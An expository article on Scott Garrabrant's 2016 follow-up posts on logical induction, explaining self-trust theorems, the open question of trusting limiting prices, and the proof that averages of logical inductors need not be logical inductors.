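# Scott Garrabrant's follow-up posts on logical inductors: self-trust and non-convexity

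## What is a logical inductor, and in what sense does it trust itself?

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and for revising those probabilities as computation goes on. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues set out the method in *Logical Induction* (September 2016) and proved that a computer program can carry it out. All five authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

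Scott Garrabrant, the paper's first author, followed it with short technical posts on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a site for research notes. In *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, posted on 20 September, Garrabrant (2016) asks whether a logical inductor can have sensible beliefs about the probabilities it would reach after unlimited time. The post shows why one easy construction fails and leaves the question open. *The Set of Logical Inductors Is Not Convex*, posted on 27 September, proves that the average of two logical inductors need not be a logical inductor.

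Other notes came out around the same time. The LessWrong index that includes MrMind's *Open thread, Oct. 03* (2016) lists another author's *Variations of the Garrabrant-inductor* on 23 September and Garrabrant's *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* on 26 September. MIRI's October newsletter (2016) announced the paper and listed both of Garrabrant's posts. Its November newsletter (2016) listed another related post, about how the limits of logical inductors are positioned relative to one another.

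### Uncertainty about a digit of π

A short program can check whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, but someone who has not run it ought to give that claim a probability of about 10%. Ordinary probability theory forbids this, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic alone, so it also follows from "1 + 1 = 2", and a reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. In effect, this rule assumes a reasoner who has already drawn every consequence of every axiom. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted probabilities for a reasoner who has not yet worked out all those consequences.

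### A market in mathematical sentences

The framework starts with a source of facts called a *deductive process*. This is a computable procedure that has output a finite set of sentences, D_n, by day n and never withdraws one. In the standard example, D_n is the set of theorems of Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the whole numbers, that have proofs of at most n characters. A *market* is a computable sequence P_1, P_2, ... in which P_n gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1. This is the price on day n of a share that pays 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, and it is interpreted as a probability. Statements about what a logical inductor "believes" or "trusts" are shorthand for statements about these prices.

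A *trader* is a betting strategy. On each day n, a program whose running time is at most polynomial in n specifies how many shares of finitely many sentences to buy or sell, as a function of the prices up to and including that day's. Because the deductive process has not settled every sentence by day n, the trader's holdings have a range of possible values, one for each assignment of truth values that does not conflict with D_n. The trader *exploits* the market if these possible values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above.

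Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the day t when the deductive process outputs the sentence, the trader could lose at most t/2. From then on, every share is a sure gain of 0.50, so the total gain grows without bound. A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved. If PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone, ten shares of φ at 0.20 and ten of ψ at 0.30 cost 5 together and are worth at least 10 once the deductive process outputs "φ or ψ".

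A market is a *logical inductor* over a deductive process if it meets the logical induction criterion, which requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits it. The criterion weakens an older test of rationality, which requires that no bookmaker can devise a set of bets (a "Dutch book") on which the reasoner is sure to lose. That test is too strict for anyone uncertain about mathematics, because a bookmaker who knows a single logical fact that the reasoner lacks can win. The logical induction criterion rules out exploitation only by strategies that a polynomial-time program can produce, and only in the long run. A logical inductor therefore remains one even if every price on day 23 is set to 0.

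Both posts rely on the restriction that the number of shares a trader buys or sells must depend continuously on the prices. Without it, a trader could exploit a sentence that is true exactly if its own price today is below 0.50. The trader would buy the sentence at any price below 0.50 and sell it at any other, making a profit whatever the price. A continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must do neither at some price in between, and the market can settle there. So instead of a sharp test such as "is the price above p?", a trader has to use a ramp, which is 0 up to p and rises in a straight line to 1 at p + δ, for some small δ.

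The existence proof also depends on continuity. For any one trader, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees prices at which the trader buys only what already costs 1 and sells only what already costs 0. A program can search for rational prices close enough to these that the trader gains at most 2^−n on day n. Garrabrant and colleagues then combine all efficient traders into one, with budgets that cap their losses and weights that shrink down the list, so that the combined trader exploits the market if any member does. Against prices chosen this way, the combined trader gains less than 1 in total, so no member exploits the market. The algorithm is of theoretical interest only, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it impractical.

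### What the criterion guarantees

For every sentence φ, the price P_n(φ) tends to a limit, P_∞(φ). Otherwise, the price would fall below one level and rise above a higher one infinitely often, and a trader could keep buying low and selling high forever. Together, the limits form a probability distribution over the complete, consistent extensions of PA. However, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function bounds how long the price of a provable sentence takes to come close to 1, since such a function would let a program decide which sentences are provable.

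Convergence alone is easy to achieve, since a program could price every sentence at 0 and raise the price to 1 when a proof turns up. Logical inductors also learn to price theorems correctly before their proofs are found, a result called *provability induction*. Let φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, ... be theorems that an efficient program can list, however long their proofs may be. Then P_n(φ_n), the day-n price of the nth theorem, tends to 1. (For refutable sentences it tends to 0.) For example, suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA cannot prove this for all inputs at once. PA can still prove it for each single input by tracing the program's full run. Provability induction puts the price of the nth case near 1 by day n, for large n, even if the run takes astronomically longer. If the price kept falling below 1 − ε, a trader could repeatedly buy, wait for the proof, and collect. If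 no efficient method predicts remote digits of π, the market prices "this digit is a 7" at about 10% until the digit is computed.

A third result, *non-dogmatism*, says that P_∞(φ) is below 1 if PA does not prove φ, and above 0 if PA does not refute φ. The proof again uses a trader, which starts with 1 to spend and so can never lose more than 1. It pays up to 0.50 for a share once the price drops below 1/2, up to 0.25 for another once it drops below 1/4, and so on. If the price sank to 0, the trader would collect shares without limit, and since PA does not refute φ, there would always be a possible case in which they all pay out.

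The important instance is Con(PA), the sentence stating that the axioms of PA never prove a contradiction. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove Con(PA) if PA is consistent, and PA does not refute it either if PA proves only truths about numbers. So P_∞(Con(PA)) lies strictly between 0 and 1, and an inductor over PA never becomes certain that PA is consistent. It doubts only the claim about all proofs at once. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the day-n price of "no proof of f(n) or fewer symbols leads from PA to a contradiction" tends to 1. The remaining doubt about Con(PA) is what defeats the easy construction in the first post.

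### A sentence about its own price

The market is a computation, so the language of arithmetic can describe its prices, and a standard device of Gödel's (the diagonal lemma) then yields sentences about their own price. For each n there is a sentence χ_n for which PA proves

χ_n is true if and only if P_n(χ_n) < 1/2.

This is a probabilistic relative of the liar sentence, "this sentence is false". A high price makes it false and a low price makes it true.

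If P_n(χ_n) were 0.45 or less on infinitely many days, χ_n would be true on each of those days, and the deductive process would eventually confirm it because PA can verify the calculation of the price. A trader could buy a share for at most 0.45, wait for the confirmation, receive 1, and repeat this forever. If the price were instead 0.55 or more on infinitely many days, χ_n would be false on those days, and a trader who sold a share would receive at least 0.55 and never owe anything on it. The same reasoning works for any margin in place of 0.05, so P_n(χ_n) must tend to 1/2. Theorem 4.11.2 of the paper shows that, for any rational p strictly between 0 and 1, the day-n price of the sentence "my day-n price is below p" tends to p.

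Each χ_n is still either true or false, depending on which side of 1/2 its day-n price falls. But that price is so close to 1/2 that no efficient continuous strategy can profit from the difference. A forecast of 1/2 is also well calibrated, since the fraction of true sentences among χ_1, ..., χ_n comes arbitrarily close to 1/2 infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to 1/2. After day n, anyone with time to recompute P_n(χ_n) exactly can tell whether χ_n is true, and the later prices of χ_n go to 0 or 1. The counterexample in the second post relies on this gap between the day-n price and what a trader with more computing time could work out.

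### Trust in later prices

To state what an inductor believes about its own later prices, one needs expected values. Let X be a quantity between 0 and 1 that a formula of arithmetic defines, for instance the price of some sentence on some later day. Its expected value on day n is

E_n(X) = (1/n) · [P_n("X > 0") + P_n("X > 1/n") + ... + P_n("X > (n−1)/n")].

This is the usual way to compute an average from the probabilities of exceeding each level, using a grid that gets one step finer each day. The more familiar sum over separate intervals could exceed 1, because early on a market may put high prices on several incompatible intervals.

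A *deferral function* f sets the later day f(n) for each day n, and f(n) must be computable in time polynomial in f(n). For example, f(n) could be n + 1 or 2^n. The time limit ensures that by day f(n), a trader has had time to work out that this is the later day for n.

Now let φ_1, φ_2 and so on be any efficiently listed sentences. Theorem 4.12.2, *no expected net update*, states that

P_n(φ_n) ≂ E_n(P_{f(n)}(φ_n)),

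where ≂ means that the difference tends to zero as n grows. The inductor's price today already equals the price it expects to set later. A simplified arbitrage shows why. Suppose the price today is 0.30 and the expected later price is 0.60. A trader buys φ_n for 0.30 and sells, for 0.60, a bundle of shares that pays out whatever the later price turns out to be. On day f(n) the trader sells φ_n at that price, which covers what the bundle costs, and is left with 0.30. Theorem 4.12.1 is the same statement for expected values of any efficiently listed quantities.

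Equality on average is weaker than trust. Someone could give a claim 50% today, expect to give it either 10% or 90% tomorrow with equal chances, and still regard tomorrow's opinion as noise. No expected net update permits that. Theorem 4.12.4, *self-trust*, excludes it. In simplified form it states

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p,

where ≳ means "at least, up to an error that tends to zero". On the supposition that it will later price φ above 95%, the inductor now gives φ about 95% or more, even if it currently finds φ unlikely.

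The exact theorem replaces the condition "the later price is above p" with the ramp that traders use. Let w be the value of the ramp at the later price, and let 1(φ) be 1 if φ is true and 0 if not. Then the expected value of w·1(φ) is at least p times the expected value of w, up to a vanishing error. This follows in two steps from Theorem 4.12.3, which extends the result on expected updates to quantities multiplied by a weight of this kind. First, that theorem lets one replace 1(φ) with the later price of φ. Second, the later price exceeds p wherever w is above zero. If the expected value of w shrinks to zero, both sides of the inequality vanish and, because of the error term, the theorem gives no information about the conditional probability.

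The theorem would be false with a sharp condition, as the liar sentence shows. Let φ_n be the sentence "the price of φ_n on day f(n) is below 1/2". If that later price is at least 1/2, φ_n is false, so the day-n price of "φ_n is true and its later price is at least 1/2" tends to 0. A sharp version of self-trust would require this day-n price to be at least half the price of the condition "the later price is at least 1/2". That condition is the negation of φ_n and has a price of about 1/2, so the day-n price would have to be at least about 1/4.

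The ramp removes the conflict. Take p = 0.49 and δ = 0.02. The later price is extremely close to 0.50, where the ramp equals 1/2, so w is almost the same whether the price falls just below 0.50 or just above it. The expected value of w·1(φ_n) is then about 0.25, which exceeds p times the expected value of w, 0.245, as the theorem requires. Garrabrant and colleagues prefer the softened version anyway, because it lets an inductor disagree with its later self on such a paradox. The inductor now gives φ_n almost no probability on the supposition that the later price will be exactly 1/2, but about 1/2 on the supposition that it will only be very close to 1/2.

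*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant 2017), a short conference version of the paper, describes inductors as placing "strong trust in their own reasoning process". This description is fair, given how little the criterion assumes, but the theorems hold along whole sequences of sentences, with errors that vanish at no stated rate, and guarantee nothing about a single sentence on a given day. They also require the later day to be one that a program can compute. It can be day 2^n or vastly further off, but no deferral function reaches P_∞.

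## Can a logical inductor trust the beliefs it would hold after unlimited time?

In the first of the two posts, Garrabrant asked whether self-trust can extend to P_∞ itself. The exact question is whether there is a logical inductor over PA such that, for every sentence φ,

(1) PA proves that P_∞(φ) exists and lies between 0 and 1, and

(2) E_n(P_∞(φ)) ≂ P_n(φ).

Garrabrant remarked that the question "might be easy", not having thought about it for long.

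For a fixed φ, both sides of (2) converge, so (2) equates two limits. A complete, consistent extension of PA settles every arithmetical sentence, including those about the limit of φ's price. P_∞ is a probability distribution over these extensions, and Garrabrant and colleagues show that the long-run expected value of a quantity is its average across them. Condition (2) therefore requires that the limit of φ's price, averaged over the extensions, equal the actual limit. The limit can differ between extensions because many of them contain false sentences, such as the negation of Con(PA).

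Condition (2) makes sense only if (1) holds, because the definition of an expected value requires PA to prove that the quantity has exactly one value. The sentence "P_∞(φ) > 1/2" abbreviates "every number that is the limit of φ's price exceeds 1/2". In an extension where the price has no limit, this is vacuously true, whatever the threshold. The formula for E_n would then count the missing limit as 1, and would do the same for the negation of φ, although the two limits should add up to 1.

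### Why the convergence proof does not run inside PA

The prices of every logical inductor over PA converge, but the proof assumes that PA is consistent. Suppose PA were inconsistent and the deductive process output a contradiction on day t. From then on, no assignment of truth values would fit D_n, so a trader's holdings would have no possible values. Exploitation would depend only on the possible values from before day t. There are finitely many of these, so they are bounded, and no trader could exploit any market. Even a market that priced φ at 0 on even days and 1 on odd days would meet the logical induction criterion.

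PA can therefore use the convergence proof to prove "if PA is consistent, then P_∞(φ) exists", but by Gödel's theorem it cannot prove that PA is consistent. The inductor also cannot ignore the case in which PA is inconsistent. By non-dogmatism, P_∞(Con(PA)) is below 1, so the extensions that contain the negation of Con(PA) have positive weight in the average.

### Why trust in later days does not reach the limit

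For any sentence φ, deferral function f and small margin ε, P_n(φ) is within ε of P_{f(n)}(φ) for all large n, because the prices of φ converge. PA can prove this for each such n by tracing the two computations. A program can efficiently list these claims about successive n, so by provability induction the inductor's prices for them converge to 1. The inductor also learns to estimate its current prices accurately, so E_n(P_{f(n)}(φ)) ends up within about ε of P_n(φ).

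If we replace P_{f(n)}(φ) with P_∞(φ), the claim concerns every day after n, and no finite computation can confirm it. It may be true for all large n even if PA does not prove it for any n. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, make a related point about probabilities that a program can compute only in the limit. At any finite step, we have no guarantee that the current value is close to the limit, or even of whether it is too high or too low.

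The arbitrage behind "no expected net update" also fails. In its last step the trader sells φ at the later price, but there is no day on which a trader can be sure of selling φ for P_∞(φ). The bundle sold against φ would be shares in sentences such as "P_∞(φ) > 1/2", which the deductive process may never settle.

### Setting every price to zero

Condition (1) is easy to meet if one gives up on (2). Garrabrant takes the algorithm from the paper and adds a clause that sets all prices to 0 forever if the deductive process ever turns out to be inconsistent. Since PA is consistent, the clause never takes effect, so the prices don't change. But PA can now prove that the limits exist, because they exist by the paper's proof if PA is consistent and equal 0 if it is inconsistent. PA can carry out this argument without deciding which case holds.

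Condition (2) fails even for a trivial truth ⊤. The price P_n(⊤) tends to 1. But PA proves that P_∞(⊤) is 1 if PA is consistent and 0 if not, so each of the sentences "P_∞(⊤) > 0", "P_∞(⊤) > 1/n" and so on up to "P_∞(⊤) > (n−1)/n" is provably equivalent to Con(PA). The expected value E_n(P_∞(⊤)) is the average of their prices, and it tends to P_∞(Con(PA)). If that limit is 0.8, the price of ⊤ tends to 1 while the expected value of its limiting price tends to 0.8. Resetting all prices to 1 instead of 0 when PA is inconsistent would cause the same failure for refutable sentences, whose prices would tend to 0 while the expected values of their limiting prices tend to 0.2.

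In the comments under the post, IAFF-User-184 tried freezing the prices when a contradiction turned up. If there is a contradiction, the limit is then the price on some later day. Self-trust does not cover that day, because the inductor comes to expect any contradiction to lie beyond the reach of every deferral function. The commenter could not make the idea work but thought something similar might.

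The same comment includes a claim that helps locate the difficulty: for any deferral function f, the expected value of P_{f(n)}(φ) is asymptotically equal to P_n(φ), whether one conditions on PA being consistent or on its being inconsistent. The commenter's proof uses the expected value of P_∞(φ) given Con(PA), which is uncomfortably close to assuming what is in question. For a fixed φ, a more direct proof is available. If the price of φ tends to 0.6, then "the price of φ on day f(n) is between 0.59 and 0.61" is true and checkable for all large n. The price of this statement tends to 1, even conditional on either supposition, because the prices of both suppositions stay away from 0. So whether PA is consistent matters only for the limit, and makes no difference to the prices the inductor expects on computable days.

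### The suggested repair

Garrabrant suggested changing the deductive process so that it adds a sentence only if that sentence is propositionally consistent with everything already there. This resembles Abram Demski's method of building a random theory one consistent sentence at a time. With this change, PA can prove that the algorithm is a logical inductor over some consistent collection of sentences, although it cannot prove that this collection is PA.

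IAFF-User-184 worked out a version of this. The deductive process runs as usual unless it meets a contradiction. After that, it adds one sentence each day, the alphabetically first that is consistent with what it has so far. The actual output is again unchanged, and the convergence proof now covers both cases, which gives condition (1). This also fixes the failure on ⊤. The process never withdraws a theorem it has output, so the limit for that theorem is 1 even if a contradiction turns up later.

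For condition (2), the commenter tried to show that the price of "P_n(φ) is within ε of P_∞(φ)" tends to 1. The commenter argued that PA proves this sentence for all but finitely many n, because the prices converge, and that its price therefore tends to 1 by provability induction. The commenter later marked the paragraph containing this argument as false and added that the correction "suggests that this construction is broken".

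The mistake lies in the order of two quantifiers. PA proves that there is some day after which the price stays within ε of its limit. It does not follow that, from some day on, PA proves of each day's price that it is within ε of the limit. For small ε, this is impossible if φ is undecided and its price tends to, say, 0.6. PA proves that if PA is inconsistent, the process eventually accepts φ or its negation, so P_∞(φ) is 0 or 1. PA also proves that the price on a late enough day is about 0.6. If PA could prove that this price is within 0.1 of the limit, it could prove that the limit is neither 0 nor 1. PA would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

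That defeats the attempted proof, but (2) might still hold for some other reason, since it concerns only the average. Neither Garrabrant nor the commenter puts numbers to this, but a rough calculation shows what would have to happen. Let the price of φ tend to 0.6 and that of Con(PA) to 0.8, and suppose that, given Con(PA), the inductor expects the correct limit of 0.6. Let b be the probability, given that PA is inconsistent, that the process ends up accepting φ. Then the expected limit is

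0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × b = 0.48 + 0.2b,

which equals 0.6 only if b is also 0.6. If the inductor becomes nearly certain that the rule accepts φ, the expected limit is 0.68, and if it becomes nearly certain of the opposite, 0.48. Nothing in an alphabetical rule ties b to the price of φ. Garrabrant's looser version has the same feature. An inconsistent PA proves every sentence, so φ and its negation both come up eventually, and the process keeps whichever arrives first while still consistent.

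This does not prove that such an inductor is impossible. The errors in the two cases might cancel, although they would have to cancel for every undecided sentence. A cleverer rule might also choose between φ and its negation in a way that looks random to the inductor, with probabilities that match the market's price. As of late 2026, the only comments under Garrabrant's post are the two by IAFF-User-184, and no later work appears to have built such an inductor or shown that none exists.

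### Would condition (2) be enough for self-trust?

Garrabrant also asked whether the self-trust theorem has an analogue for P_∞, and whether condition (2) would imply it. Under this analogue, the inductor's current probability for φ, conditional on P_∞(φ) being above p, would be about p or more.

A liar sentence about the limit suggests that (2) is too weak, at least when applied to one sentence at a time. Let φ be a sentence for which PA proves

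φ is true if and only if P_∞(φ) < 1/2.

An inductor might assign probability 0.5 to P_∞(φ) being 0.2 and 0.5 to it being 0.8. The expected limit is then 0.5. The probability of φ is the probability that the limit is below 1/2, which is also 0.5, so (2) holds for φ. But if the limit is 0.8, φ is false, so the inductor gives φ probability 0 conditional on that limit, while self-trust requires about 0.8. Conditional on the limit being 0.2, it gives φ probability 1.

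Replacing the sharp condition with a ramp does not help. With a ramp that rises from 0 at 0.70 to 1 at 0.75, the expected value of the ramp times φ is 0, but self-trust would require at least 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The ramp worked for the finite version only because the later price was sure to be very close to 1/2. For the limit, (2) fixes only the average and permits any spread around it. The imagined inductor is badly wrong about itself, since its price for φ tends to 0.5 and it gives that limit probability 0.

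Nobody has constructed an inductor with the beliefs in this illustrative example, and condition (2) may rule them out because it applies to all sentences at once.

Paul Christiano's *reflection schema* is a stronger condition that would exclude them directly. It requires that whenever the probability of φ lies strictly between rational numbers a and b, the distribution gives probability 1 to the sentence stating that it does. If the probability of φ is 0.5, such a distribution cannot divide its probability for that value between 0.2 and 0.8. It must give probability 1 to the value being within any given margin of 0.5, so its expected value for its own probability of φ is correct, as (2) requires. The softened form of self-trust then follows for each fixed sentence.

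Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Sam Eisenstat constructed such a distribution in *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*. A program can approximate it in the limit, as it can P_∞. Their method keeps the base theory from proving much about the distribution, so the distribution can assign the right probabilities to statements about itself. They call this "technical and not fundamental". The construction removes one possible reason for pessimism, that no distribution of roughly this complexity could estimate its own values correctly. Answering Garrabrant's question would still require a logical inductor whose prices converge to a distribution like this, and a proof in PA that they converge.

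### The limit is not itself a logical inductor

Using the final prices P_∞ from the start and never changing them does not give a logical inductor. P_∞ is not computable, so it does not meet the definition of a market. By April 2018, a forum user writing as Diffractor had shown, in *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, that a trader could exploit these fixed prices even if the computability requirement were waived.

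The proof uses a binary tree of sentences with 2^m sentences at level m, where exactly one sentence at each level is true and the deductive process never settles which. Claims about the first m digits of an unknown string of zeros and ones have this form. On day n the trader sells whatever it holds and spends 1 on shares of the nth sentence in the tree. Prices never change, so each sale recovers the purchase price, and the trader can never lose more than 1. The prices at level m must add up to 1, or there would be a risk-free profit, so at least one sentence there costs at most 1/2^m. At level 10, a stake of 1 buys at least 1,024 shares of that sentence, each of which might pay 1. Following the cheaper branch at each level gives an infinite path along which the trader's possible gains grow without bound.

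The same strategy is dangerous against a genuine logical inductor because the price can fall between the purchase and the sale. The trader could lose its whole stake repeatedly, with no bound on its total losses.

Diffractor had built the tree for PA from consistency statements. Eisenstat replied that some of the branches are impossible, since the consistency of PA plus Con(PA) implies the consistency of PA. Self-referential sentences like those used in *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* fix this problem.

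Diffractor took the result as a sign that the logical induction criterion is too strong, calling it "a restriction on the dance of the traders as they approach the limit". The post proposes two ways to weaken the definition of exploitation. One is to count unbounded gains only if they occur in a set of possible worlds with positive probability. The trader above makes unbounded gains in a single world that no program can list, and *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* argues that a market need not rule out unbounded gains in a world that nobody could name. The other is to require that the trader's gains tend to infinity. They don't in the example, where they are −1 most of the time and occasionally jump.

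Eisenstat argued that the second change would not be enough to allow P_∞. A trader could look for sentences φ_1, φ_2 and so on such that the conjunction of the first n has a price of at most 1/2^n, and spend 1/2^n on the nth conjunction. The trader spends at most 1 in total, each purchase buys at least one share, and if all the sentences are true, the gains tend to infinity. Eisenstat sketched this argument without working out how to make the trader's strategy continuous.

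Arguably, the criterion needs no repair. Logical inductors treat their later prices as improvements on their current ones at every horizon that a program can reach, which is most of what one would want from a process approaching a limit. P_∞ is a fixed list of prices, so it cannot respond to anything the deductive process outputs. If that process began to supply the theorems of PA plus Con(PA), a market stuck at 0.8 for Con(PA) would lose 0.2 to a trader on every share, forever. A criterion that admitted P_∞ would admit a market that learned nothing from its source of theorems and merely happened to start with prices that suited it.

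## Is the average of two logical inductors also a logical inductor?

Sam Eisenstat asked whether, given two logical inductors over the same deductive process, every weighted average of their prices with rational weights is a logical inductor too. There is some reason to expect a yes. If the prices in two markets converge, so do the averages, and if both markets learn to price a list of theorems near 1 before the proofs arrive, so does the average. But in *The Set of Logical Inductors Is Not Convex*, Garrabrant constructs two logical inductors whose average an efficient trader can exploit. (A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members.)

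### The counterexample

Let P be any logical inductor over PA. For each n, let φ_n be the liar sentence for P, which is true exactly when P_n(φ_n) < 1/2. Then P_n(φ_n) tends to 1/2 as n grows.

Let f(n) be the time it takes to compute P_n(φ_n). Anyone with that much time on day n can learn whether φ_n is true. No polynomial in n bounds f(n). If one did, a trader's program could compute the price in advance, then buy φ_n when it's true and sell it when it's false, gaining about 1/2 each time. The continuity requirement wouldn't prevent this, because the program would write the bet as a fixed number of shares that doesn't vary with the price.

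Garrabrant builds the second inductor, P′, with the algorithm from the original paper, but lets traders run for any time polynomial in f(n). These include all the ordinary traders, so P′ is a logical inductor in the ordinary sense. They also include a trader that computes P_n(φ_n), bets on φ_n accordingly, waits for the deductive process to settle the sentence, and starts again with a new one. This trader would exploit P′ if the day-n price of φ_n in P′ kept straying from the truth, so that price tends to 1 along the true sentences and to 0 along the false ones. This is possible because φ_n is about the output of P, which makes it paradoxical only for P.

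Now average the two markets. On day n, the price of φ_n is close to

(1/2 + 1)/2 = 3/4 if φ_n is true, and (1/2 + 0)/2 = 1/4 if φ_n is false.

A polynomial-time trader doesn't have time to compute whether φ_n is true, but it can infer the answer from the averaged price. It buys a share when the price is near 3/4, sells one when the price is near 1/4, waits until the deductive process proves or refutes the sentence, and repeats. The wait always ends because PA proves or refutes every φ_n. For example, if the trader buys a share of φ_1000 for 0.74 on day 1,000, it receives 1, perhaps billions of days later.

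From some day on, the trader buys only shares of true sentences and sells only shares of false ones, so it earns about 1/4 per round. It has only one bet open at a time and can make only finitely many mistakes before the prices come close to 3/4 and 1/4, so its possible losses are bounded while its gains grow without limit. Trading continuously doesn't reduce its long-run profit, because its purchases can follow a ramp that rises from 0 at a price of 0.6 to 1 at 0.7, and eventually no relevant price falls on the ramp.

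### Unequal weights

Garrabrant's post covers only the equal average, but the proof extends directly to other weights. Put weight λ on P and 1 − λ on P′, where λ is a rational number strictly between 0 and 1. The day-n price of φ_n then approaches

λ/2 + (1 − λ) = 1 − λ/2 if φ_n is true, and λ/2 if φ_n is false.

The trader gains about λ/2 per round, whether it buys at the higher price or sells at the lower one. With λ = 0.01, the prices are about 0.995 and 0.005, and the trader gains half a cent on the dollar each time. Because it can trade forever, mixing just 1% of P′ into P is enough to make the market exploitable. With λ = 0.99, the prices are about 0.505 and 0.495. The trader gains 0.495 per round, but it needs a much steeper ramp and must wait until the prices have settled more closely.

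The argument fails at λ = 0 and λ = 1 for different reasons. At λ = 0 the market is P′, which prices the true sentences near 1 and the false ones near 0, so a correct bet earns nothing. At λ = 1 the market is P, where a correct bet would earn 1/2, but the gap of 1 − λ between the prices of true and false sentences is zero, so a trader can't tell from the prices which bet is correct. So among the mixtures of this pair with rational weights, only P and P′ are logical inductors.

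For some other pairs, the average is a logical inductor. If P′ differs from P in its prices on only finitely many days, then so does the average, and it is still a logical inductor.

### Averaging and calibration

A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for instance, 75% of the events it gives a probability of 75% happen. The averaged market is badly calibrated on the sentences φ_n, because the ones it prices near 3/4 are always true and the ones it prices near 1/4 are always false. Neither P nor P′ has this problem. P prices all of them near 1/2, which is a fair price for a trader who can't tell the true ones from the false ones, and P′ prices the true ones near 1 and the false ones near 0.

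Statisticians had already found the same problem in ordinary forecasting. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, showed that any non-trivial weighted average of distinct, calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated. Hora (2004), cited in *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), had shown the same for combinations of two calibrated forecasts that each give a whole probability density, for example over tomorrow's temperature.

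For yes-or-no events, a short calculation shows why. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let p and p′ be two calibrated forecasts of it. Calibration implies that the long-run average of p·Y equals that of p², and likewise for p′. For the mixture q = λp + (1 − λ)p′, however,

average of q·Y − average of q² = λ(1 − λ) × average of (p − p′)².

If q were calibrated, the left side would be 0, so the two forecasts would have to agree almost always. If half of the liar sentences are true, the right side is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 for the equal average of P and P′.

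This theorem alone does not answer Eisenstat's question. Two inductors could price Con(PA) at 0.3 and 0.8 forever, and no bet on it would reveal an error because the deductive process never settles that sentence. To exploit an average, a trader needs sentences that do get settled and an efficient way to recognise the miscalibrated ones, and Garrabrant's construction provides both.

Ranjan and Gneiting recalibrate the average by passing it through a curve from a flexible family. On the liar sentences, a suitable curve would push 3/4 up towards 1 and 1/4 down towards 0. But no single curve could correct the whole market. If three quarters of the sentences on another list are true, in a pattern that even the stronger traders can't predict, both inductors price those sentences at about 3/4, and their average is correctly about 3/4 too. A curve that moved 3/4 up to 1 would make these prices wrong.

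Averaging forecasts often works well in practice. *Combining Predictive Distributions* describes its success as "ubiquitous", and researchers usually respond to its faults by refining it. For example, *Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings* (2024) found that a more flexible version gave substantially better wind speed forecasts. A weather service can tolerate a small loss of accuracy, but even a small error violates the logical induction criterion if a trader can recognise the error and bet on it forever.

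### A stronger and a weaker inductor

The proof works because P′ resists much more powerful traders than P has to. Other sentences could replace the liar sentences. Suppose no efficient method can predict whether the digit in place 10^n of π is even. P would price that claim at about 1/2 on day n, while an inductor built against traders with enough time to compute the digit would price it near 0 or 1. Their average would fail in the same way. Liar sentences have the advantage that P provably prices them near 1/2, whereas nobody has proved that the digits of π are hard to predict.

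An inductor's strength depends partly on which days one looks at. Garrabrant proved in *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* that if P is an ordinary logical inductor, its prices on days 2^(2^n) (4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on) form a logical inductor against traders that can run for exponential time. The deductive process has to be sampled on the same days.

To prove this, suppose that an exponential-time trader exploits the prices on those days. For some constant c, its running time in round n is at most c·2^(n^c). Now define a trader against P that trades only on days of the form 2^(2^n), when it makes the exponential trader's round-n trades. Because 2^n outgrows n^c, the day number 2^(2^n) eventually exceeds c·2^(n^c). The new trader therefore runs in time polynomial in the day number, as an ordinary trader must, and it exploits P. This contradicts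 the assumption that P is a logical inductor.

The converse is false. If only the prices on days 2^(2^n) have to meet the criterion, the prices on all other days can be anything and need not even converge. Garrabrant also can't take P′ directly from the theorem, because the sparse sequence is an inductor over a much faster deductive process, while Eisenstat's question is about two inductors over the same process.

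Under the non-convexity post, a commenter noted that the two inductors have "distinctly different strengths" and asked what happens if they can see each other. One version of this question is whether the average is a logical inductor when traders in each market may also use the other market's prices. Garrabrant's pair would not both be logical inductors in this setting, because a trader in P could learn from φ_n's price in P′ whether φ_n is true, then buy or sell it in P at about 1/2.

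None of the other comments answers the question. One natural attempt at a proof is to take a trader that exploits the average and copy its trades in both markets, but this fails because it may be that neither copy exploits the market it trades in. The two copies' gains average to the original trader's gains, so at least one copy must make unbounded gains. However, that copy might also risk unbounded losses, offset only by the other copy's winnings in the other market.

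### Traders that buy less as the price rises

Another commenter described a setting where averaging does work, involving what they called convex gamblers or traders. *On the computational feasibility of forecasting using gamblers* explains the idea. A gambler is a continuous rule that turns each forecast into a bet. A convex gambler has a convex function F of the forecast and always bets in the direction in which F decreases fastest. At a forecast that minimizes F, the gambler's bet has no positive expected gain, whatever the true probabilities are.

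A weighted sum of convex functions is convex, so one can merge a list of such gamblers, with fixed weights, into a single gambler. The forecasts that are safe against all of them together are those that minimise the merged gambler's function. If two forecasts minimise a convex function, every average of the two also minimises it, so the safe forecasts form a convex set after any history.

This avoids the counterexample because a convex gambler never buys more shares when the price goes up. At price p, the gambler buys −F′(p) shares, where F′ is the slope of F and a negative number of shares means a sale, and the slope of a convex function never decreases. The trader in Garrabrant's proof is excluded because it sells at 1/4 and buys at 3/4.

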